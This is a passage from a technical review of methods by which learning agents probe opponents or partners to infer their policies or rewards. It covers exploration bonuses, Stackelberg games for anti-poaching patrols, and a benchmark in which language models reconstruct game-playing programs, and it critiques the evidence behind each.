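| Game reward and classifier | 0.173 ± 0.016 |
| Game reward only | 0.143 ± 0.020 |

Removing the bonus but keeping the classifier lowers the success rate by 0.38, more than nine tenths of the full method's gain over game reward alone. The learner has the same ability to represent its partner but is no longer rewarded for seeking information. Training without the bonus soon settled on policies that never visited the lower room, whereas the learner with the bonus went there about once every five episodes. This test isolates the incentive to probe more cleanly than the comparisons with rival methods do, though Ma and colleagues did not test a learner that visited the lower room at random.

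The test partners were also not entirely unfamiliar, because Ma and colleagues drew the preferences of both training and test partners from the same nine recipes and varied only how the partners moved and how often they acted at random. When the partner changed without warning after five episodes, the learner could detect the change from its rewards and start exploring again, with a success rate of 0.435.

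Ma and colleagues' poker results are weaker evidence of probing. In Kuhn poker, a game with three cards, the players reveal their cards in a showdown only if neither folds. The learner averaged 0.047 chips a game over 100 games, compared with 0.027 for the best rival method and 0.077 for a player who knew the best response in advance. Ma and colleagues point out that in the first ten games their learner reached a showdown 64% of the time, compared with about 60% for one of the rivals. That difference is less than half a showdown in ten games, so most of the learner's advantage probably came from making better use of information available to both methods.

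An information-gain bonus can also shrink during play. HORIZON, the agent in *Hierarchical Belief Modeling for Zero-Shot Opponent Adaptation in Partially Observable Multi-Agent Navigation*, plays Lux AI Season 3, in which two teams of spaceships compete in a series of five matches. Hidden features of the map stay fixed within a series but change between series. HORIZON receives a bonus for learning these features, and the bonus shrinks from match to match, so the same information earns a larger bonus early on, when the agent has more matches left in which to use it.

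Without the bonus, the share of matches won fell from 0.72 to 0.66. The share of five-match series won fell from 0.77 to 0.70, a drop of about two and a half standard errors with 500 series. The win rate improved by 8 percentage points between the first and fifth matches, compared with 16 with the bonus. The designers did not test a constant bonus, so the experiment does not show that fading the bonus helped.

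More importantly, this bonus concerns only the map. HORIZON separately classifies the opponent's style as one of four types after each match, and it receives no reward for provoking the opponent into revealing that style. Removing the part of the agent that adapts to the opponent's style lowered the match win rate from 0.72 to 0.68, but this comparison doesn't measure the effect of probing either.

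*Proactive Planning through Active Policy Inference in Stochastic Environments* (Poulin, 2018) bases the bonus on the learner's uncertainty about the target. The learner keeps an estimate and a variance for each parameter of the target's policy. It receives extra reward for reaching situations where the target's choice depends on uncertain parameters. Once every variance falls below a threshold, the bonus disappears and the learner returns to its own task.

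In Poulin's main test, a learner and a target crossed a small grid from different corners, and a collision ended the attempt. Over 50 trials, the bonus brought the learner's estimate close to the target's policy sooner, but the learner reached its own goal less often than one that planned only for that goal. Poulin notes that probing can raise the score only if there is something worth learning. This target just headed for its corner, so a more precise model of it seems to have helped little.

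A related experiment gives some idea of when choosing data helps. The learner did not act alongside the target but could choose where the target's demonstrations began. With only two four-step demonstrations per round, starting them where the learner was uncertain improved its estimate faster than random starts did. With ten six-step demonstrations per round, random starts did better. They already covered the grid widely, while the chosen starts concentrated on a few uncertain areas.

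### Knowing the opponent is not enough

A learner that identifies its opponent correctly still has to decide what to do. *Orchestrating Level-K Policies Against Unknown Opponents in Partially-Observable Dynamic Games* (Kalanther, Bharvirkar and colleagues, 2026) studies this choice in a pursuit game where a team of two pursuers has to catch an evader before it reaches its destination. One pursuer sees a large area from above, and the other moves on the ground and can make the catch. Obstacles often hide the evader from both.

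The evader uses one of nine policies, built by level-k reasoning. A level-0 evader ignores the pursuers' strategy, and each higher level is a trained response to pursuers of the level below. The pursuers have nine policies of their own, each trained against one level of evader, and can switch between them at every step. Kalanther and colleagues compared several ways to choose:

- An offline classifier estimated the evader's level after training on games in which the pursuers never switched policies. The pursuers then used the response trained for the most likely level.
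- An on-policy classifier worked in the same way, but trained on games that its own choices had produced, much as DAgger does.
- A return-trained selector learned through reinforcement learning which policy led to the most reward. It never had to name the evader's level.

The selector's average return was 11.2% higher than the on-policy classifier's and 19.8% higher than the offline classifier's. The on-policy classifier was more accurate than the offline one and had a higher return, so better identification helped. But the selector often chose a policy other than the one trained for the evader's true level. Late in the game, it chose the matching policy about as often as random selection would, or less often.

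The best response to the most likely opponent can perform poorly on average. Suppose the evader is level 1 with probability 0.4, and level 2 or 3 with probability 0.3 each. If the best response to level 1 catches it in 70% of games and the others in 20%, it catches the evader in 40% of games on average. A policy that catches each level in 50% of games is better, although it may not be the best response to any of them.

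Kalanther and colleagues also tested what would happen if the pursuers learned the evader's level for certain partway through a game. The pursuers followed a classifier's choices until then, and switched to the matching policy for the rest of the game. The later they learned the level, the worse they did, and after a long enough delay they did worse than the return-trained selector, which never learned it for certain. Each policy had trained from the start of a game against its own evader, so it could be a poor choice in positions that other policies had created.

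These results favour training on return over matching the most likely type. They leave open whether beliefs help, because neither classifier-based method weighed the other possible levels when it chose a policy. They also don't show how much probing contributed. The selector may have learned to put the pursuers where they could see more of the evader, or it may have chosen policies that worked reasonably well against several levels.

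Training on return alone did badly in both Zhou and colleagues' tasks and Ma and colleagues' kitchen, probably because the learners had more to discover than Kalanther and colleagues' selector did. The selector started with nine competent policies, and almost any choice among them produced useful experience. The robots and the cook had to find a sequence of unrewarded actions and learn how to use the result. Zhou and colleagues explain that a task policy can succeed after a useless probe, and training then wrongly credits the probe for the success. Rewarding identification can help the learner overcome this difficulty, even where return is the better final objective.

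The reward should also favour information that is useful for the task, because an estimate can be accurate enough by a general standard and still be too inaccurate on the one property that matters. *Poke and Strike* (2025) compares rewards for robots that explore an object's physical properties before using it. Exploration succeeded about as often with a reward that ignored the task (91.7%) as with one that took it into account (92.3%), but task success was 47.3% with the first and 90.1% with the second.

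### Language models that adapt over several games

Researchers now apply the same training ideas to language models. In *MAGE*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to play three games in a row against an opponent with a fixed strategy. After each game, the model writes a reflection on its mistakes and a plan for the next game, and it reads these notes when it plays again. In training, it meets a population of opponents and is not told which one it faces.

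The model's reward for each game is its result minus the previous game's result. Over three games, these differences add up to the result of the last game:

R₁ + (R₂ − R₁) + (R₃ − R₂) = R₃.

A model that maximised this sum could lose the first two games on purpose if that helped it win the third. But Yang and colleagues discount rewards from later games by a factor of 0.6 per game. Leaving aside the discount within each game, the return for a move in the first game is 0.4R₁ − 0.12R₂ + 0.72R₃. Losing the first game still lowers this return, but the third game has the most weight.

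In noughts and crosses against a search program, the model reached a success rate of 67.2%, compared with 41.4% for a model trained on single games and 60.2% for one trained on the total result of several games. Training over several games therefore seems to help, but it is unclear how much of the improvement came from learning about the opponent, because the main measure counts a success if the model wins at least once in the games played so far. A player that had a 31% chance of winning each game and learned nothing between games would reach 67% over three games.

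Against a much stronger version of the search program, the model's draw rate rose from 81.2% to 100%. This shows better defence, but a perfect player can always draw at noughts and crosses without knowing anything about the opponent. The model also did slightly better against the weaker program after practising against that program alone than after practising against the whole population.

Kuhn poker would be a better test of probing, since the opponent's habits are hidden and knowing them can change the best play. The model won 65.6% of the time, the same as the model trained on single games. Prompting the model without further training gave 64.8%. Yang and colleagues regard 65.6% as the highest rate possible against these opponents, so exploration could improve on prompting alone by less than one percentage point.

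## Inferring an opponent's rewards in leader-follower games

Practising against a population helps a learner only if the next target resembles one it has met. Rangers trying to stop poaching in a particular park may have no such population, and they have to plan patrols before they know how the poachers will react. But they can change the patrols and see where the poachers go.

Game theorists call this a Stackelberg game. One player, the leader, commits to a policy, and the other, the follower, sees it before acting. *Learning to Play Multi-Follower Bayesian Stackelberg Games* (2025) contrasts this with games such as the prisoner's dilemma, in which the players choose at the same time. The leader's policy can involve chance. For example, the rangers might commit to patrolling the north on 70% of days and the south on the rest, so the poachers know these frequencies but not where the rangers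 will be today. In this section, the leader is the learner and the follower is the target.

Suppose the poachers nearly always go south under this policy. That record predicts their behaviour well as long as the patrols stay the same. It does not show what they would do if the rangers moved south, because it does not show why they go there. They might stay if they go for the animals, but they would move north if they go to avoid the patrols. If the rangers knew how much the poachers valued the animals and how much they minded the patrols, they could calculate how the poachers would respond to any patrol schedule, including an untried one.

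Kleine Büning, George and Dimitrakakis (2021) point out in *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games* that a leader's commitment is a way of designing the follower's environment. In their example, a person is heading for a place in a maze, and the learner, who doesn't know which place, decides which doors to unlock. Each choice of doors gives the person a different maze, and the path they take rules out every reward function under which another path would have been better. The learner can therefore vary the maze by unlocking different doors, much as Amin and Singh did by moving walls.

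In an October 2026 paper, Bergerault and colleagues ask whether the leader can learn enough about the follower's rewards to choose a good policy, without requiring it to recover those rewards exactly. Their measure of loss compares the leader's average reward under the best policy with its average reward under the policy that looks best according to the estimated rewards. In both cases the follower responds according to its true rewards. The rewards are strategically identifiable if enough data of a given kind can make this loss as small as desired.

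### A follower that makes mistakes

Bergerault and colleagues assume that the follower usually, but not always, chooses the action with the highest expected reward. If the leader plays action a with probability μ(a), the follower's average reward for action b is

r_μ(b) = Σ μ(a) r(a, b),

where the sum runs over the leader's actions. The follower then chooses b with probability

ν(b) = exp(η r_μ(b)) / Σ exp(η r_μ(b′)),

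where the sum runs over all the follower's actions b′. This is the softmax rule, which Sadigh and colleagues also used for their drivers. The number η measures how consistent the follower is. At zero it chooses at random, and as η grows it chooses the best action more reliably. For rewards between 0 and 1, Wu, Fang and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse Game Theory for Stackelberg Games*, cite experiments with people that put this number between 4 and 16.

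The follower's mistakes make its rewards easier to learn. If it always took the best action, the leader would find out only which action it preferred. With a softmax follower, the leader can also work out by how much, since

r_μ(b₁) − r_μ(b₂) = (1/η) log(ν(b₁)/ν(b₂)).

If η is 2 and the follower picks b₁ 60% of the time and b₂ 40%, the difference in reward is about 0.20.

The size of such a difference can change which action is best for the leader. In an example from Wu and colleagues, the follower gets 0.9 from its first action and 1 from its second, whatever the leader does. A perfectly rational follower would always choose the second, so the leader's best reply would be an action that earns 1.1 against it. But with that action, the leader loses 99 points whenever the follower chooses the first. A softmax follower with η = 7.6 chooses the first 32% of the time, so the leader would lose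 about 31 points a round on average, whereas its other action would earn about 32.

Wu and colleagues prove that if a leader with m actions can observe the follower's exact choice probabilities, the responses to m policies are enough to determine everything that affects the follower's behaviour, however many actions the follower has. The policies need only be linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted combination of the others, so the leader could commit to each of its actions in turn. If the leader sees only one choice per round, it needs more rounds to estimate the probabilities, but for typical followers the number of rounds grows only slightly faster than the product of the two players' numbers of actions. Earlier methods could need exponentially many rounds against a perfectly rational follower.

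### What one policy leaves open

A passive learner that watches the follower respond to a single policy may never learn enough. Bergerault and colleagues prove this in their Lemma 2, using two possible followers. One gets 0.75 for matching the leader's action and 0.25 for not matching it, and the other gets the reverse. The leader has two actions and earns 1 point whenever the follower chooses its first action. With η = 2, the follower chooses that action with these probabilities:

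| Leader plays its first action | Matching follower | Mismatching follower |
|---|---:|---:|
| Never | 27% | 73% |
| Half the time | 50% | 50% |
| Always | 73% | 27% |

If the leader always mixes its actions evenly, both followers choose at random, and the leader cannot tell them apart however much data it collects. The best policy against one follower is the worst against the other. The leader's losses against the two followers add up to 0.46 whatever policy it finally picks, so it loses at least 0.23 against one of them.

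The lemma extends this to any policy that the leader might keep using. For each such policy, there are two followers that respond to it identically but require different policies from the leader. No method that uses only these responses can guarantee a loss below a certain constant with probability above one half. The constant depends only on η and is about 0.13 for η = 2. Amin and Singh found the same failure of identifiability in a fixed maze, but Bergerault and colleagues express it as a loss to the leader.

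The exact tie at 50% keeps the proof simple, but the difficulty does not depend on it. The follower's preference between its two actions may vary with the leader's action, so there are two unknown numbers. From data on a single leader policy, the learner can infer only a weighted average of them. Data from a second policy would provide the second equation needed to solve for both, whether the learner chose that policy or watched another leader adopt it.

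The leader can also solve the problem if it partly knows the form of the follower's rewards. Bergerault and colleagues assume that the follower's reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as the number of animals in a place and how often rangers visit it, so the leader has to learn only the weights, ω. If the follower has many actions and there are few weights, its responses to a single leader policy may provide enough equations to find all the weights.

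### The most informative commitment

To choose among policies, Bergerault and colleagues use Fisher information, which measures how sensitive the probabilities of the possible observations are to the unknown weight. For a single weight ω and an observed choice b, it is

F(ω) = E[(d log P(b | ω) / dω)²].

If F is zero, small changes in ω don't change the probabilities, so observing the choice doesn't help detect those changes. After n independent observations, a good estimate has a standard error of about 1/√(nF), so a policy with four times the Fisher information needs a quarter as many rounds for the same precision. With several weights, F becomes a matrix that also shows which combinations of weights the observations help determine.

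Bergerault and colleagues built a game in which most policies provide little or no information. The follower has two actions. It earns ω if it plays its second action while the leader plays action 1, and nothing otherwise. The true value of ω is 1, and η is 2. When the leader plays action 1, it gets 1 point if the follower plays its second action and none if the follower plays its first. When the leader plays any other action, it gets 0.75 points whatever the follower does.

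If the leader commits to action 1, the follower plays its second action with probability e²/(1 + e²) ≈ 0.88, so the leader earns 0.88 on average, more than the 0.75 it gets by playing safe. But a leader that believes ω is 0 expects the follower to choose at random, which would make action 1 worth only 0.5. It therefore plays safe. The follower responds randomly to the safe actions whatever ω is, so the leader never learns that its belief is wrong.

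If the leader plays action 1 with probability μ₁ and the follower plays its second action with probability p, the Fisher information is η²μ₁²p(1 − p). With ten leader actions, the possibilities compare as follows:

| Leader's policy | Follower plays its second action | Fisher information | Standard error after 100 rounds |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Always action 1 | 88% | 0.42 | 0.15 |
| All ten actions equally often | 55% | 0.01 | 1.0 |
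| Always a safe action | 50% | 0 | No estimate |

Action 1 is the better choice if ω is above about 0.55. After 100 rounds of committing to action 1, the leader's estimate of ω would nearly always be on the right side of this threshold, compared with about two times in three after 100 rounds of the even mixture.

The even mixture yields so little information because the information depends on the square of μ₁. The follower responds to the leader's average behaviour, in which action 1 is diluted by nine actions that have no effect. A leader that committed fully to one randomly chosen action each round would play action 1 in a tenth of the rounds and gain an average of 0.042 per round, four times as much information as the mixture yields.

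A leader that believes ω is 0 can still calculate that committing to action 1 would be informative, because that action's Fisher information at ω = 0 is 1. When Bergerault and colleagues ran the game, their algorithm learned ω quickly. They compared it with a leader that drew a new random policy each round and one that drew a single random policy and kept it. Neither found useful information efficiently, and both fell further behind as the number of leader actions grew. The game was designed to produce such a gap, so the result shows what a leader can gain by planning when informative policies are rare, but it doesn't show how common that situation is.

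### The algorithm and its guarantee

The full algorithm works as follows:

1. In a warm-up phase, the leader commits to a set of policies that it has calculated in advance to cover every weight it could learn about.
2. It estimates the weights by maximum likelihood, choosing the values that make the follower's observed choices most probable.
3. Using this estimate, it finds the policy that would add the most Fisher information relative to what it already has.
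4. It commits to that policy, observes one choice by the follower, and updates its estimate.
5. After repeating steps 3 and 4 for K rounds, it calculates the best policy for the estimated rewards.

The comparison in step 3 directs the leader towards weights it knows little about. Suppose it has 100 units of information about one weight and 4 about another. A policy that adds 1 unit for the first weight scores 1/100 = 0.01, while one that adds 0.5 units for the second scores 0.5/4 = 0.125. The leader chooses the second policy even though it adds less information in total.

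Bergerault and colleagues also prove a limit on how fast any method can learn. With d weights and K rounds, there are games in which every method has an average loss of at least R√(d/K)/44 for some value of the weights, where R is the largest reward the leader can receive or lose. The result holds when d is at least 32 and K is at least 4d. In these games, one of the leader's d actions slightly influences the follower, and the leader has to find it. With 100 actions and 10,000 rounds, the influential action raises the probability of the desired response from 50% to 51.25%. If the leader tries each action 100 times, the standard error of each estimated probability is 5 percentage points, four times the effect.

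They prove that, with high probability, their algorithm's loss is at most of order d/√K, ignoring logarithmic factors and some fixed parameters. This bound falls with the number of rounds, K, as fast as the lower limit allows, and halving it takes four times as many rounds. However, it grows in proportion to the number of weights, d, while the lower limit grows only as √d. Bergerault and colleagues also state an upper limit of order √(d/K) on the algorithm's average loss, which would remove this difference, but it does not seem to follow from the high-probability result.

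Like planned probing, random probing usually gives the leader some information about every weight, so the leader's loss should also fall in proportion to 1/√K. Planning is useful because it reduces the number of rounds needed for a given precision, by a factor of about 42 in the sparse game compared with the even mixture.

The warm-up is necessary because the most informative policy depends on the weights the leader is trying to learn, so a leader with a poor estimate of ω could easily pick the wrong policy. Suppose ω in the sparse game were 5 instead of 1. If the leader always played action 1, the follower would choose its second action 99.995% of the time. Its choices would vary so little that the Fisher information would be only 0.0002. Playing action 1 a fifth of the time would make the follower less predictable, and the leader would learn about 90 times as much per round.

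In the theorem, the length of the warm-up grows exponentially with η and with the largest possible size of the weights, so it can be impractically long. For the park in Bergerault and colleagues' main experiment, the formula gives nearly 100,000 rounds, even without its constant and logarithmic factors. The experiment used at most 1,600 observations, and a warm-up of 50 rounds made little difference. The algorithm may thus work well without the long warm-up, but the theorem does not guarantee this.

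### Patrols in a simulated park

The experiment simulates Lobéké National Park in Cameroon, using a benchmark based on recorded elephant movements. The park is a 5-by-5 grid with 23 accessible cells. The rangers choose how often to use each of 23 patrol schedules, and a simulated poacher responds by choosing a cell. The poacher's reward depends on three features of a cell: its value, how much of it the patrol covers, and the product of the two. Full coverage reduces a cell's value to the poacher by two thirds. The learner knows the features but not their weights.

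Bergerault and colleagues compared their algorithm with the two random leaders and with three methods that learn from an expert. These methods use responses to a fixed patrol policy that is already an equilibrium of the game, which is a considerable advantage because somebody must have solved the game before the learner starts. One of them also used the expert's own actions, which gave it twice as much data.

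Over 50 runs, active learning roughly matched or beat every other method. Its advantage was clearest when the rangers used the learned rewards for a new purpose, such as protecting a different set of cells. Bergerault and colleagues tested ten such objectives, chosen from 500 candidates to differ from one another as much as possible. On the original objective, the best expert method came much closer to active learning.

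Lemma 2 probably does not explain these results. The poacher has 23 cells to choose from and only three unknown weights, so its responses to one policy allow 22 comparisons between cells, which is very likely enough to identify the weights with unlimited data. The expert methods may instead have been limited by learning from a single good policy. A good patrol covers valuable cells more heavily, so value and coverage tend to rise together in its data, which makes their effects harder to separate. An active leader can patrol a poor cell heavily, or leave a rich one unguarded, and see how the poacher responds.

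The active learner also did better than the leader that drew a new random policy every round, so planning helped more than variety alone. But the learner knew the right features and the softmax rule, and the simulated poacher followed that rule exactly, whereas real poachers would be less predictable.

### Separating a few candidates

A leader that already has a short list of possible followers does not need to estimate weights. *Active Inverse Learning in Stackelberg Trajectory Games* (Ward, Yu and colleagues, 2023) considers a robot that has learned about several types of people beforehand and must work out which type it has just met. Each player's action is a whole path. The robot announces its path, and the follower tracks all or part of it, with some noise.

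For every candidate, the robot predicts the follower's average position over time and how widely the actual positions will scatter. It then looks for the path that makes the two most similar predictions as different as possible. For example, three candidates might have predicted positions that lie on a line, with the same scatter. One path would put them at 0, 1 and 4 metres, and another at 0, 2 and 4. The first path has a larger sum of squared distances between pairs (26 against 24), but the robot chooses the second because its smallest squared distance is 4 rather than 1, which makes the closest two candidates easier to tell apart.

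Ward and colleagues tested this in two simulated games. In one, the leader sent three rovers in different directions to find out which of them the follower was pursuing. In the other, a driving assistant recommended a path around a bend to find out whether a driver would go slower than the suggested speed, keep to it or exceed it.

The planned paths were compared with random ones in 100 simulations. In the pursuit game, planned paths brought the belief orders of magnitude closer to the truth than random paths did. In the driving game, planning gave a clear advantage only after the first six seconds. The driver had to stay on the road, which left the assistant less room to draw out differences.

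The comparison in the pursuit game may exaggerate the benefit of planning. Ward and colleagues drew the random positions from within 0.3 metres of the centre, but they seem to have limited only the speed and acceleration of the planned paths. If so, the planned rovers could keep moving apart while the random ones stayed close together. Random paths over a wider area might have done much better.

### What the leader pays to learn

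Neither Ward and colleagues' robot nor Bergerault and colleagues' algorithm accounts for the reward the leader loses while learning. This loss could be large in the sparse game. If ω were really 0, each round of action 1 would earn the leader 0.5 instead of 0.75, so it would lose 12.5 points over 50 test rounds.

Chen, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Active Inverse Methods in Stackelberg Games with Bounded Rationality*, include this cost in the leader's choice. In each round, their leader picks the action that minimises

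expected cost − ρ × Fisher information,

where ρ is the value it places on information. With several unknown parameters, a single number summarises the Fisher information matrix, such as the amount of information about the combination of parameters that the action reveals least about. The weight ρ shrinks over time, and falls almost to zero whenever the latest observation has hardly changed the estimate. The bonus in Ma and colleagues' cooking game also faded, but over the course of training, whereas this one fades while the leader is playing.

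Under the same rule, a leader in the sparse game that believes ω is 0 will explore by committing to action 1 only if ρ is above 0.25, because doing so lowers its expected reward by 0.25 and brings 1 unit of Fisher information. If ρ starts lower, or falls below 0.25 before the estimate has improved enough, the leader plays the safe actions and learns nothing more.

Chen and colleagues tested their methods in a simulated game with continuous actions and three unknown parameters. When the leader's only goal was to learn the parameters, 20 rounds of planned actions gave less variable estimates than 20 rounds of random ones. When the leader also took its costs into account, it came closer to the ideal action in the early rounds of a 100-round test than a leader that always took the action that currently looked best, but the latter eventually caught up.

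The other leader could catch up because Chen and colleagues assume that every action the leader might take is enough to identify the follower's parameters. A leader that never explores on purpose therefore still learns from ordinary play, and probing gives only a temporary advantage by speeding this up. In the sparse game, the same leader would keep choosing a safe action and never catch up, so the advantage of probing is permanent.

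Chen and colleagues' assumption also affects how their leader probes. When the leader's only goal is to learn, it looks for the action with the most Fisher information in the current round, ignoring what it already knows. Under their assumptions, it eventually settles on a single action and keeps repeating it. Repeating one action would fail in the games of Lemma 2, where no single policy is enough.

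They also report how close the leader's action was to the ideal one, but not the leader's total cost over the 100 rounds, so it is unclear whether exploring lowered that total.

### Followers that do not fit the model

All of these methods depend on choosing the right features to describe the follower's rewards. If poachers also care about the distance to a road, and the features don't include it, the algorithm will attribute the road's effect to other features. Bergerault and colleagues point out that a leader can avoid this problem by treating the reward for every pair of actions as a separate unknown. In the Lobéké park, this would mean 529 unknowns instead of three. Because the guaranteed loss grows roughly in proportion to the number of unknowns, the leader would need about 30,000 times as many rounds for the same guarantee.

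The leader may also face a different follower each round, as in *Learning in Bayesian Stackelberg Games With Unknown Follower's Types* (2026). In that paper, each follower is drawn at random from several types, and the leader doesn't know the types' rewards or how common each type is. In one version of the problem, the leader sees only the follower's action. If 60% of the responses are b₁, there may be one inconsistent follower who slightly prefers b₁, or 60% of followers may always choose it while the rest never do. These two cases can lead to quite different responses to a new policy, so a leader that assumes a single softmax follower could be badly wrong.

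Even a single follower may react to the leader's earlier policies as well as the current one, as does the follower in *Optimism as a Vulnerability*, which is still learning its own payoffs. A leader that applied the softmax formula to this follower's choices would mistake the effects of past policies for preferences. Bergerault and colleagues also assume a myopic follower, which maximises its reward in the current round and never misrepresents its preferences to influence the leader's later policies.

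The theory covers only games in which each player acts once per round. Real patrols and drives involve many steps, and the leader's policy affects which situations the follower encounters. Bergerault and colleagues regard such games as an open problem, because the leader would have to both choose which situations to explore and estimate rewards from whole sequences of actions. Kleine Büning and colleagues had already made some progress in the cooperative case. Their learner estimated rewards much better when it could vary its policy than when it observed its partner in a fixed environment. But the partner shared the learner's goals and knew its entire policy at the start of each episode, and rangers cannot assume either about poachers.

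## Language models that reconstruct game-playing programs

The rangers in the Lobéké simulation knew which features a poacher cared about and only had to learn three weights. A learner that faces a computer program has no fixed formula to start from, because the program can follow any rule its author could write. RevengeBench, the June 2026 benchmark by Rahmani and colleagues, tests how well language models can reconstruct such programs from their behaviour in games.

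The targets come from *CodeClash* (2025), a benchmark in which language models compete by writing programs that play against each other. Rahmani and colleagues collected about 15,000 of these programs, removed broken ones and near-duplicates, and kept 40 for each of five games. They rated each game's 40 programs in a tournament and used the 15 strongest as targets, 75 in all. The targets are 29 to 443 lines long. None of them adapts to the learner or is written to mislead it.

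The learner works in a Linux terminal and starts from a simple program that can play the game. It has five rounds to turn this into a copy of the target. Each round goes as follows:

1. The learner receives records of the target's matches against 20 opponents, drawn from the other 39 programs for that game.
2. It also receives a list of the situations in which its current program would have acted differently from the target.
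3. It then has 30 steps for reading records, running analyses and editing its program. During these steps it can write up to five probe opponents. Each plays the target, and the record joins the learner's data at once.

A passive learner goes through the same rounds but cannot write probes.

### Why a probe has to be a program

Because the learner cannot set up situations directly, even a simple question about the target can take some work to answer.

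In BattleSnake, each program steers a snake around a grid to find food and avoid collisions. In one match, GPT-5 observed the target program's snake move up where a simple food-chasing rule predicted left. GPT-5 hypothesized that the target preferred vertical moves when two moves brought it equally close to food. If the nearest food is straight ahead, a snake with this preference moves the same way as one that prefers horizontal moves. The two differ only when the food lies diagonally, for example two squares up and two to the left.

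GPT-5 couldn't control where the food appeared, so it had to write another snake, let the two play, and search the record for situations that revealed the target's policy. Its snake chose among safe moves in a fixed order of preference. Avoiding walls and bodies keeps the match going, so the target makes more decisions in more varied positions. GPT-5 concluded that the target first discards unsafe moves, then heads for the nearest food and prefers vertical moves in a tie.

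### Action distance

Two programs can be written quite differently and still play identically, so Rahmani and colleagues compare actions rather than code. The target plays a match, and at every step they work out what the learner's program would have done in the same situation. Each pair of actions gets a distance between 0 and 1, and a missing or invalid action counts as 1:

| Game | What the program chooses | Distance between two choices |
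|---|---|---|
| BattleSnake | One of four directions | 0 if they match, 1 if not |
| Halite | A command for each cell it controls | Share of cells with different commands |
| Poker | Fold, check, call or raise | 1 if only one folds, otherwise the difference in the amount raised |
| RoboCode | A tank's speed, three turning rates and firing power | Average difference, with each setting scaled to its range |
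| RobotRumble | A move or attack for each robot | 0 if they match, 0.5 if only the direction differs, 1 otherwise, averaged over robots |

Poker amounts are on a logarithmic scale. If a player with S chips raises by x under one program and by y under the other, the distance is

|log(1 + x) − log(1 + y)| / log(1 + S),

where checking or calling counts as a raise of zero. With 1,000 chips, raises of 90 and 100 are only 0.015 apart, a raise of 100 and a check are 0.67 apart, and folding is at distance 1 from either.

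The main score is the share of the starter program's distance that the learner removes. A learner that reduces the distance from 0.50 to 0.14 scores 72%. The score uses the learner's best round, even if later edits made the program worse.

Because the target always chooses the moves, a learner cannot score well by steering matches towards easy situations. But the score covers only situations that the target reaches, so a small distance does not guarantee that the two programs are functionally similar, although Rahmani and colleagues claim it does. A copy playing on its own may reach other situations, as the cloned kart controller did.

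### How much the models recovered

Across twelve models, average recovery ranged from 34% for GPT-oss-120b to 72% for GPT-5. The top four all exceeded 68%. Complete recovery was rare. GPT-5.5 at low reasoning effort achieved it most often, removing at least 99% of the distance for 7 of the 75 targets. Stronger players were no harder to reconstruct than weaker ones, although all the targets came from the top of the ratings.

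The learner's working environment mattered a lot. In most tests, the model could only type terminal commands. When GPT-5.5 worked in OpenAI's coding tool Codex instead, its mean distance fell from 0.15 to 0.12, and more reasoning effort reduced it to 0.08. That closed 83% of the initial distance, the best result in the study. Stronger models have come out since June 2026, so the limit is probably higher now.

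The averages also hide weak results in RoboCode. As a baseline, Rahmani and colleagues drew five other programs at random for each target and took the closest. The baseline's distance was 0.10. GPT-5 reached 0.08, but the three other models in the detailed comparison scored between 0.16 and 0.20, so an unrelated program from the collection was often a better copy of the target than the one these models wrote.

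### With and without probes

Four models did the task both with and without probes. The table gives the mean action distance without probes, then with them. Lower is better:

| Model | BattleSnake | Halite | Poker | RoboCode | RobotRumble | Mean |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 0.27 → 0.19 | 0.52 → 0.44 | 0.12 → 0.05 | 0.18 → 0.16 | 0.20 → 0.19 | 0.26 → 0.20 |
| GPT-5 | 0.17 → 0.15 | 0.37 → 0.31 | 0.05 → 0.05 | 0.08 → 0.08 | 0.12 → 0.14 | 0.16 → 0.15 |
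| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.21 → 0.32 | 0.24 → 0.21 | 0.10 → 0.08 | 0.17 → 0.17 | 0.44 → 0.38 | 0.23 → 0.23 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.24 → 0.21 | 0.30 → 0.36 | 0.05 → 0.06 | 0.20 → 0.19 | 0.31 → 0.33 | 0.22 → 0.23 |

Rahmani and colleagues report that probing helped in 16 of the 20 model-game pairs. But their table shows that five pairs got worse with probing, so at most 15 could have improved, and three of those 15 show no difference after rounding.

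On average, probing lowered the distance by 0.013, and nearly all of that reduction came from DeepSeek v4 Pro. The average effect for the other three models was about zero. Even for GPT-5, probing lowered the distance much less than Codex or extra reasoning did for GPT-5.5.

Probing made GPT-5.4-mini's reconstruction worse in BattleSnake, where its distance rose from 0.21 to 0.32, the largest change in either direction in the table. This contradicts the paper's introduction, which says that probing helps some models and does not hurt others. An appendix says more accurately that probing can occasionally hurt weaker models.

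### How much of this is noise

Each model in the comparison had only one run per target and condition. To see how much scores varied between runs, Rahmani and colleagues ran Gemma 4 31B five times on every target, against the same opponents. They calculated a reliability coefficient, which is close to 1 when scores differ mainly because some targets are harder than others, and close to 0 when the differences are mostly noise. The coefficient was 0.85 in Poker and 0.81 in BattleSnake, but only 0.41 in RoboCode, 0.19 in RobotRumble and 0.07 in Halite.

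Gemma's final distance for the same target typically varied by about 0.21 between runs in Halite and 0.10 in BattleSnake. If the other models' best scores vary as much, the difference between two conditions over 15 targets has a standard error of about 0.075 in Halite and 0.036 in BattleSnake. The improvements in Halite, which look like some of the largest benefits of probing, would then be only about one standard error. In BattleSnake, DeepSeek's improvement would be a little over two standard errors and GPT-5.4-mini's loss about three, so the clearest single effect in the study may be that probing made GPT-5.4-mini worse at BattleSnake.

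DeepSeek's improvement in Poker may come mostly from one target. Without probes, its distance averaged 0.12, with a standard deviation of 0.24 across targets. These figures are almost exactly what would result if every submission failed on one target, scoring 1, and the other 14 targets averaged about 0.06. In that case, DeepSeek did about as well on those 14 targets without probes as with them.

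### A passive learner with plenty to watch

These gains are far smaller than those of Shu and colleagues' grid-world learner, which was compared with a passive baseline that watched its target in one fixed setting. If each round's draw is independent, a passive learner in RevengeBench sees about 38 of the 39 available opponents by the end. These opponents differ in style and skill, so they put the target in a wide range of situations without any help from the learner.

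The final test also favors the passive learner, because it measures how well the copy predicts the target's moves against opponents from the same pool, and passive data cover those situations best. For example, a probe might reveal that the target plays badly when an opponent shadows its every move. If no program in the pool does this, the discovery hardly affects the score, although it could be very useful to a rival. A test against new kinds of opponents might show a larger benefit from probing.

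A learner that uses all its probes also sees up to 25 more matches over the five rounds than a passive one. Rahmani and colleagues did not include a baseline in which a passive learner gets the same number of extra matches against random opponents, so some of DeepSeek's gain could come from having more data rather than from choosing it well.

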